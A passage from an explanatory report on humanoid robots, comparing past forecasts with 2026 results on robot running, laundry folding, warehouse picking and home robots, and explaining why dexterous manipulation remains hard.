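Brooks is right that no robot has yet woven between other runners on an ordinary street, which some respondents may have imagined. But the fastest human runners don't do this either, because they race at the front, on closed and marked roads, usually behind a lead vehicle. If Kiplimo had run at his record pace beside Lightning, with a fence between them, he would have lost by almost seven minutes. A 5 km race like this would need permission and a fence, but no new technology.

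The milestone is therefore met on the most natural reading, which is about speed on a road, but not if "race through city streets" means sharing the street with people. The question's wording allows both readings. On the first, the 2016 median of 2026 was very accurate, the combined forecast was about two years too late, and the 2022 median was six years too late.

The survey counts a task as feasible if a laboratory could do it within a year, which makes the 2022 answer look slightly worse. Honor did it within about a year of starting to build humanoids, so the task was probably feasible, in the survey's sense, around the time of the 2025 race, even though most of the robots in that race failed to finish.

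### Why running improved so quickly

Most of the speed came from applying an existing method. Fern and his colleague Jonathan Hurst helped build Cassie, a pair of robot legs that ran 5 km outdoors in about 53 minutes in 2021. Hurst believes Cassie was the first two-legged robot to control its own running outdoors using reinforcement learning. Fern thinks robots like Lightning probably use the same technique, with training in simulation.

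In this kind of training, the program controlling a simulated robot earns a reward for moving forwards and loses some if the robot falls. Thousands of simulated robots can practise at once, and their falls do no harm. For running, this largely removes the danger of damage and injury that the 2016 Stanford panel saw in trial and error. Engineers also vary the friction, the slope and the robot's weight during training so that the finished program works on real roads, which never exactly match the simulation.

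Simulation works well for running because the motion repeats. If each step covers two metres, a half-marathon takes more than 10,000 nearly identical steps. The robot touches only the ground, which is hard and mostly flat, and a simulator can calculate that contact fairly well. Success is also easy to measure by how fast the robot runs without falling.

Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that motors were already good enough for short distances, but that cooling was the bottleneck over long ones. The heat in a motor's windings grows with the square of the current, so a motor that pushes twice as hard produces about four times as much heat. It can withstand that heat for ten seconds but not for 50 minutes. Honor cooled Lightning's motors with circulating liquid, using a system adapted from its phones.

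Honor also designed the robot's body for this one purpose. Lightning has huge motors at the hips and knees, a lean torso, and arms just big enough to help it balance. Its shins and feet are very light because a runner loses energy each time a foot hits the ground. The most that a moving part can lose when it stops is its kinetic energy,

E = ½mv²

where m is the mass of the part and v is its speed. Doubling the speed quadruples this energy, while halving the mass of the foot halves it. Fast running therefore favours thin legs with the heavy motors high up.

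Fern sees no scientific advance in the 2026 race. He attributes the change over the previous year to "good old-fashioned engineering and investment". This makes the 2022 forecast more puzzling, since Armstrong and Sotala had argued that people can predict progress fairly well when it depends on work and money. Most likely, the respondents didn't know that the necessary insight already existed. Cassie had run its 5 km a year before they answered, but Hurst thinks perhaps six people in robotics understood at the time what it meant. Most of the survey's respondents worked on machine learning, not on robots.

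### Why it says little about handling objects

Brooks argues that people wrongly infer a robot's other abilities from its performance on one task, as they would with a person. He says a machine can perform one task superbly without having any of the skills that would accompany it in a human. A person who can run a half-marathon in under an hour, for example, almost certainly has good balance, good eyesight and the ability to fold a shirt. The robot Lightning is an extreme case because it has practically no hands and so can't fold anything.

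The features that made running easy to learn are mostly missing from manual work. A shirt lies differently each time and changes shape when the robot touches it, so there is no single movement to perfect. Simulating cloth is also much harder than simulating a foot on asphalt. The robot has to notice when something is slipping and judge when the job is done, whereas a runner's progress is obvious. Ding says people wrongly think a record half-marathon is harder than folding laundry. The surveyed researchers made a similar mistake about robots when they expected laundry folding to come first.

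The race is better evidence about durability. An engineer from the winning team said that structural reliability and liquid cooling could carry over to industrial uses (PBS, 2026). That is plausible, since any working robot has to avoid breaking and overheating. But a factory shift lasts eight hours, much longer than the 50-minute run, and an employer wouldn't want a crew following each robot.

Hurst is more enthusiastic about the race than Brooks and thinks robotics has now reached the scale at which the hard work can begin. His company, Agility Robotics, has spent much of the past two years getting its humanoid, Digit, to operate safely in a warehouse, whereas the Beijing race relied on a fence for safety.

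### RoboCup's goal for 2050

Football would test many abilities that the Beijing course did not. RoboCup's goal is for a team of fully autonomous humanoids to beat the World Cup winners under the official rules by 2050. More than half of the time between the first RoboCup tournament, in 1997, and that deadline has passed. The organisers set the goal as a target and gave no probability, so it cannot be scored as a forecast.

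When teams of humanoids played three-a-side football in Beijing in June 2025 without human control, several struggled to stay upright, and staff carried some off on stretchers. Tiangong Ultra is already fast enough in a straight line, averaging more than 40 km/h over its fastest 100 metres, while the fastest footballers reach about 37 km/h. But a footballer also has to turn, control a moving ball and guess what 21 other players will do. Against people, a robot would have to tackle without injuring anyone, and a World Cup team probably wouldn't agree to play until it could.

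Whether the 2050 target is realistic depends largely on when AI becomes much better. If superintelligence arrives around 2030, engineers would have about 20 years of its help before the deadline, and the target might even look cautious. If the LEAP panel's median date for AGI is right, engineers would have almost no time to use such help before 2050.

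## Humanoid robots at housework and manual work

The AI Impacts respondents expected robots to fold laundry well before they could outrun people, but robots outran people first. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed the best robots available in February for Epoch AI and found that they took about five times as long as a person to fold towels and at least ten times as long to fold jeans. The 2016 forecast that a robot would match a shop assistant at folding by 2022 was therefore at least three years too early.

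### Forecasts about chores

*The Future(s) of Unpaid Work* surveyed 29 AI experts in the UK and 36 in Japan on how much of 17 kinds of housework and care machines could take over within ten years, according to Jesus College, Oxford. The average estimate was 39% of the time people spend on this work, but only 28% for care, such as teaching a child (University of Oxford, 2023). By task, the average estimates ranged from 21% for physical childcare to nearly 60% for grocery shopping, according to the University of Oxford's *40% of time spent on mundane chores could be automated*.

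The 39% is a share of time, not the share of chores that robots will be able to do. The experts' most confident forecast was for grocery shopping, and it could come true without a robot entering anyone's home. A family that orders its food online saves most of the time it would spend on a trip to the shop, although one person still picks the food off the shelves and another drives it to the house.

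Experts in the two countries disagreed about how much time people would save. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI reports that British men were more optimistic than British women, while in Japan women were more optimistic than men. The researchers suspect that Japan's unequal division of housework is part of the reason, according to the institute. With 65 people split into four groups, a few unusual answers could produce a difference like this. Jesus College warns that the sample isn't statistically representative.

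The LEAP panel has had a survey wave on robotics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The slow scenario in the panel's first wave had robots loading dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030. By February 2026, a humanoid from the American company Figure could load a dishwasher, add the detergent and start the machine, taking about 40% longer than a person. It couldn't manage small cutlery, and Figure hadn't shown it working in a second kitchen. For the dishwasher part of the slow scenario to come true, robots therefore had to do little more than repeat in some ordinary homes what one had already done in a single kitchen.

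Forecasters on Metaculus are more optimistic. In July 2026, 112 of them gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot costing less than $20,000 and able to learn new tasks from video would be on sale before 2030 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*). The price is hardly an obstacle, since the Chinese company Unitree already sells a humanoid for $13,500. The learning is less certain, and a robot that can learn a task from video might still do it too badly to be worth buying.

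### What robots could do in early 2026

Rivière and Denain graded each task by how close robots were to doing it for a living:

- **Early research stage:** robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- **Significant limits in lab:** robots have shown individual skills, but with severe constraints.
- **Validated in lab:** robots have most of the necessary abilities and are reasonably reliable in controlled surroundings.
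- **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task in the real world, within a small area or a narrow role.
- **Production deployment:** robots do the task commercially, at a proven profit or saving, and meet the safety and quality standards of the trade.

They judged whichever robot did the task best, humanoid or not, and excluded machines that people steer or that repeat a fixed routine. Several of the best results come from a pair of arms mounted on a table or a wheeled base, so the grades are more likely to overstate than understate what humanoids can do.

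| Task | Grade | Success | Speed | New objects and places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on jeans and similar items | 5 times slower than a person on towels, at least 10 times on jeans | 50 unfamiliar items in a new home |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Often fails at the first try | Slow, in videos sped up as much as tenfold | Unfamiliar homes and objects |
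| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot has done the whole job | About 40% slower at the dishwasher | Some cleaning of surfaces in unfamiliar homes |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | Unclear | 2.5 times slower on a sandwich | None shown |
| Picking warehouse items | Production deployment | Over 99% | Close to a person's | Thousands of kinds of object, in a workplace built for the robot |

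The laundry figures for clothes come from Physical Intelligence, a company that trains large AI models to control robots. If failures are independent, a robot that folds each T-shirt correctly 95% of the time will fold 20 without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Occasional mistakes hardly matter for laundry, because the owner can refold a shirt.

The best evidence of steady work is from DYNA Robotics, whose robot folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, 99% of them to an acceptable standard. In an earlier test it folded about 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, with 99.4% success and at a reported 60% of human speed. The robot took about 100 seconds per napkin, which implies that a person would take about a minute, so either the fold was elaborate or the comparison understated human speed. DYNA's improved model folds about 40 shirts an hour,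 or one every 90 seconds, which is well below the shop assistant's speed that the AI Impacts milestone requires.

Another of the survey's milestones is assembling any Lego set, which nobody seems to have tested as worded. The closest task in Epoch AI's assessment is assembling IKEA furniture, which Rivière and Denain place at the early research stage. In the best demonstration, a robot at Berkeley held planks in position while a person drove in all the screws.

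Robots tidy better than most people would probably expect. Physical Intelligence trained a model on data from about 104 homes, and its robot then put clothes in laundry baskets, stored loose objects and made beds in homes it had never been in. Mistakes and slowness also matter less in tidying, since a robot that drops a sock can pick it up again and the owner may be at work all day.

Mistakes in cooking have much worse consequences. A robot that turns an egg too late can't try again with the same egg, and some mistakes start fires. Robots have grilled meat, made an omelette and spread peanut butter, usually after a person had done any peeling and cutting. None had made a pasta dish or a salad, not counting appliances such as the Thermomix, and none had learned a new recipe by building on earlier ones.

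In warehouses, the leading robots look nothing like people. Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm that moves goods between storage pods and compartments, and it handles a bag of sweets more gently than a book. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to drive it into place first. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such machines succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. At 300 items an hour, a robot that succeeds 99% of the time needs help three times an hour, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time needs it about once every three hours. One employee could therefore look after many more of the more reliable robots.

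The best industrial results for humanoids are more recent and come from their makers or users. In an unedited video, Figure's robot sorted packages for an hour with about 95% accuracy, at roughly a quarter of an average worker's speed. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims that humanoids can plug flexible connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. If that is accurate, it is the strongest evidence so far that a humanoid can do a delicate manual job, though it covers only one task on one product.

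Rivière and Denain argue that slowness isn't the main obstacle, partly because a robot can work 20 hours a day. This holds for a robot working at half a person's speed, which would do ten hours' worth of human work a day. But they report that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. At four times slower, a robot sorting packages for 20 hours does five hours' worth of human work, less than one shift. The argument is better for homes, where few owners would mind if folding laundry took all afternoon.

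Robots fail at about 88% of household tasks, according to a figure from Stanford's yearly AI Index that circulated in the spring (Ticong, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*). This is much worse than any of the results above, but it is compatible with 95% success on T-shirts. Companies publish results for tasks they have trained a robot to do, while an average over many chores includes tasks that no one has trained a robot to do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the failure rate of AI agents, which work on computers, at roughly one in three. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, but like the other evidence, they suggest that physical work is harder for AI than computer work.

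### Why handling objects is so difficult

Robots already deliver meals and carry goods around hospitals, so getting from place to place is no longer the main problem. Rivière and Denain explain that a robot can be 10 cm off course without harm when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass.

#### Contact forces

Once a robot touches something, a small error in position becomes a force. For a simple elastic contact,

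F = kx

where x is how far the robot has pushed past the surface and k is the stiffness of the contact. Suppose a metal finger on a hard object has a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre. Moving it 1 mm too far produces 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10 kg suitcase. With a rubber fingertip of 1,000 newtons per metre, the same error produces 1 newton. This is why engineers like soft fingers and suction cups, which forgive errors that the robot's control program makes.

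The robot also has to choose how hard to squeeze. Two fingers holding an object of mass m will keep it from slipping if each presses with a force N of at least

N = mg / 2μ

where g is the strength of gravity and μ measures the friction between finger and object. For a paper cup of coffee weighing 0.3 kg, with μ at 0.5, that is about 3 newtons. If the cup is wet and μ falls to 0.1, it is about 15 newtons, which could well crush the cup. The robot needs a force between the one that drops the cup and the one that crushes it, and it can't see μ in a photograph. A person doesn't calculate any of this. Nerve endings in the fingertips detect the tiny vibrations of an object that is starting to slip, and the hand tightens.

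#### Soft objects

Six numbers describe a wooden block's position and orientation, but a towel needs far more because its parts can shift relative to one another. Even a crude model that treats the towel as a grid of 20 by 20 points needs 1,200 numbers, and the robot can see only the points on top. Pulling a corner changes most of those numbers. Bin bags, bedding, bread and the flexible cables that CATL's humanoids handle are hard to describe for the same reason.

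#### Changing rooms

A warehouse operator can build shelves to suit a robot and keep people out of its way, but homes differ from one another and change from day to day as owners buy new pans and move the furniture. Rivière and Denain therefore consider the main bottleneck to be transfer, a robot's ability to do a learned task with new objects or in new places without retraining. They warn readers not to assume a robot can do this unless a company has shown it. Robots have progressed furthest with laundry and tidying, but nobody has tested some ordinary variations of these tasks, such as using an appliance with unfamiliar controls.

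Long chores make this worse, because each step can fail. If clearing a kitchen takes ten steps and the robot has a 95% chance of succeeding at each, it has a 60% chance of finishing without a mistake. If a new kitchen lowers the chance for each step to 80%, the chance of finishing without a mistake falls to 11%. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again will do better, which is one reason tidying has gone well.

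#### Scarce data

To teach a robot a task, a person usually controls it remotely and does the task hundreds of times, and a neural network then learns to imitate the recordings. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot to lace shoes in an easy arrangement, and the robot succeeded 70% of the time. With a messier arrangement and 3,000 demonstrations, it succeeded 40% of the time. Even at 30 seconds each, 3,000 demonstrations take 25 hours.

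Developers hope to reduce this cost by first training a model on a lot of general data, as they do with language models. The Toyota Research Institute compared such a model with models trained on one task each, in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. The general model did as well or better on nearly every task. This is encouraging evidence of transfer, but developers still add demonstrations of each difficult task to get good results.

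Better general AI helps robots less than one might expect, since a model that can prove theorems can't necessarily pick up a cup. In tests by Anthropic, AI models handled objects far better through a program already trained to turn camera images and instructions into arm movements than by controlling the arm directly. Putting a model in charge of that program still gave somewhat worse results than leaving the program alone, although the strongest models helped with tasks it couldn't do by itself. Earlier models had ruined most of the program's work, so the newest ones are at least becoming useful for supervising it.

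### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, the roboticist from the 2016 Stanford panel, published a list of dated predictions, including some about what robots would be able to do. He promised to review it every year until 2050. Most of the predictions take the form "no earlier than", meaning that he expects something not to happen before the given date. The table combines his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) with his summer update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

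| What a robot will do | No earlier than | Brooks's view in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Lab demonstration 2025, in use 2028 | Counted as correct 18 months early |
| Help elderly people physically with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | Counted as correct 18 months early |
| Find its way around almost any US home, with steps and clutter | Lab demonstration 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | No demonstration yet |
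| Have dexterous hands that are generally available | 2030, and by 2040 | Open |
| Seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 | Open |

Brooks has been right so far, but "no earlier than" predictions are easy to get right in a field that moves slowly. "No earlier than 2028" is correct whether the robot arrives in 2028 or never arrives. Brooks seems to treat his dates more like estimates, because he writes that the lack of progress puts his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots in danger, and slow progress can't make a "no earlier than" date wrong. Judged as estimates, several of the dates were too early, and he says himself that he was too optimistic.

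Brooks's 2018 list is still informative because he made it when many people in the industry were promising much more, and his dates have been more accurate than the companies'.

In March 2025 Brooks added a prediction that could fail if progress is fast: "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". It will be hard to judge because "pathetic" is vague, and Brooks allows that robots' dexterity may improve markedly by then and still be pathetic by comparison. If a humanoid in 2035 can load any dishwasher but can't thread a needle, he and the robot's maker could both claim to be right.

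He also has a commercial interest, because his company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled robots for warehouses. He complains that investors have asked him why he bothers, since they expect humanoids to take over most jobs in two years. That interest is no reason to dismiss his arguments, which he sets out in enough detail to check.

### Whether robots need a sense of touch

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, Brooks aims his main argument at companies such as Figure and Tesla, which planned to train humanoids on videos of people using their hands. He argues that before machine learning had its great successes in recognising speech, labelling images and producing text, people had already worked out how to record the right information and prepare it for a machine. For example, telephone engineers had found which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand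 speech, and people had been writing language down as symbols since long before computers existed.

There is no standard way to record what a hand feels, store it and play it back. Brooks thinks dexterity depends on the hand's touch receptors. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 of them, including around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. A video shows where the fingers went but not how hard they pressed. He concludes that the companies are collecting the wrong data, and that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

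His most vivid evidence is a pair of films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long.

The woman does still light the match, only four times slower. That is about the speed of Figure's robot at the conveyor belt, and it would often be good enough in a home. The experiment shows that touch makes people much faster and surer, but not that a machine can't manage without it. Unlike a robot trained only on video, though, the woman could still feel the forces in her muscles and the rest of her fingers, and she had spent her life learning to use matches with full sensation.

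Physical Intelligence, which builds large robot models, gave the most direct reply. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, published 15 household challenges in September 2025, partly to find the limits of robots that rely on cameras. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. Within about three months, Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15, including spreading peanut butter and using a key, with robots that had no force sensors. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson says he "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do.

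The robots have a camera on the wrist, close to the fingers, which can indirectly measure force by showing how far something bends. Force equals stiffness times the distance bent, so a rubber finger with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre that bends by 2 mm is under a force of 2 newtons. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the camera shows the knife pressing into the bread. The method should work less well for stiff objects, which hardly bend, and for anything the fingers hide from the camera.

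This result is strong evidence against the claim that robots need touch sensors to do delicate tasks, but weaker evidence against the rest of Brooks's case. Physical Intelligence used simple grippers, not humanlike hands, and trained its robots on recordings of people controlling them. Those recordings contained movements that worked on that same machine, which videos of human hands don't. Rivière and Denain also report that the robots succeeded only about 52% of the time on average across these challenges, each of which required just one success on film. Holson warns that the robots might fail with a different table, light or sock, and that each step towards handling such changes seems to take ten times as much data.

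The warehouse evidence slightly favours Brooks. Amazon gave Vulcan force sensors to detect contact with objects, and it is among the few machines in Epoch AI's assessment that handle fragile objects reliably enough for daily commercial use. Perhaps cameras are enough for a robot to demonstrate a task, but touch helps it reach the last few percentage points of reliability that businesses pay for.

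Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. His change of mind is better evidence than a company's enthusiasm, because he designed the test and had expected robots to keep failing most of it for longer. But he also points out that Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009 and he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

### Robots in customers' homes

1X Technologies opened orders for Neo, a humanoid for the home, in late 2025 and expected to deliver the first ones to American customers during 2026, according to The Robot Report (2026). Neo costs $20,000, or $499 a month. It can do some basic things by itself. For a complex chore it doesn't know, the customer books a session in which a 1X employee supervises it remotely, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid robots at home*.

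Brooks wrote in January that every humanoid company's plan for customers' homes involved a remote operator. Loki Robotics, whose wheeled robots clean offices and campuses, says they also needed a person to take control in many unusual situations.

Each remotely operated session in a real home gives the company another demonstration to train on, in the kind of messy room its laboratory lacks, so remote operation isn't necessarily a sign of failure. But operators' wages limit how far the price can fall. If an operator costs $20 an hour, a monthly fee of $499 pays for about 25 hours. That covers about 40% of the time for a robot that works two hours a day, and leaves nothing to pay for the robot itself. The business works only if robots quickly come to need less human help, or if one person can watch many robots. Some customers will also dislike having a stranger look around their bedroom.

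Two-legged robots raise a separate safety problem. Factory robots must have a button that cuts the power to their motors, and a humanoid balancing on two legs may fall on somebody when the power goes. Companies can make the robot lighter, as several have, but a light robot can't carry much or support an elderly person who leans on it. Holson prefers a robot with arms and a head on a wheeled base, which stops without falling over.

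Some of the industry's leaders are cautious. In a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article that Brooks quotes, the head of Weave Robotics compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer, meaning that the idea was right but the technology wasn't ready. People who need to raise money have reason to sound more confident, so such admissions are probably sincere.

Sales forecasts are more optimistic, and many come from people with money at stake. Brooks cites the head of a humanoid company who said that 10% of American households, or about 13 million, would have humanoids by 2030. Bank of America, which like other large banks earns money from investment in new industries, expects far fewer. Fortune (2026) reports that the bank forecasts worldwide shipments of 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. If shipments grow by the same percentage each year, they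 will total about 2.4 million over those five years, for all uses. That is less than a fifth of the number the company head expects in American homes alone.

Independent forecasters can be even more optimistic than a bank. The median forecast on Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) was that companies would sell 4.7 million humanoids for housework before 2031, almost twice the bank's implied total for all kinds of work. Only 17 people had answered, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 1.6 million to 11.3 million.

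Professional forecasters on Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* disagree in much the same way about warehouse robots. Nathan Metzger thinks several companies will almost inevitably be selling competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. Ľuboš Saloky considers humanoids still experimental because they are slow and expensive, use a lot of energy, and lack good perception and dexterity. Yann Riviere adds that replacing seven million workers would take many robots, however capable they were. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) treats factories and the supply of parts as limits on the number of robots, even if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work.

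These sales figures don't measure what the robots can do. The bank's projection could prove accurate even if the robots needed remote operators for anything harder than fetching a drink. A better measure of progress would be how many hours a robot works in an ordinary home between calls for human help.
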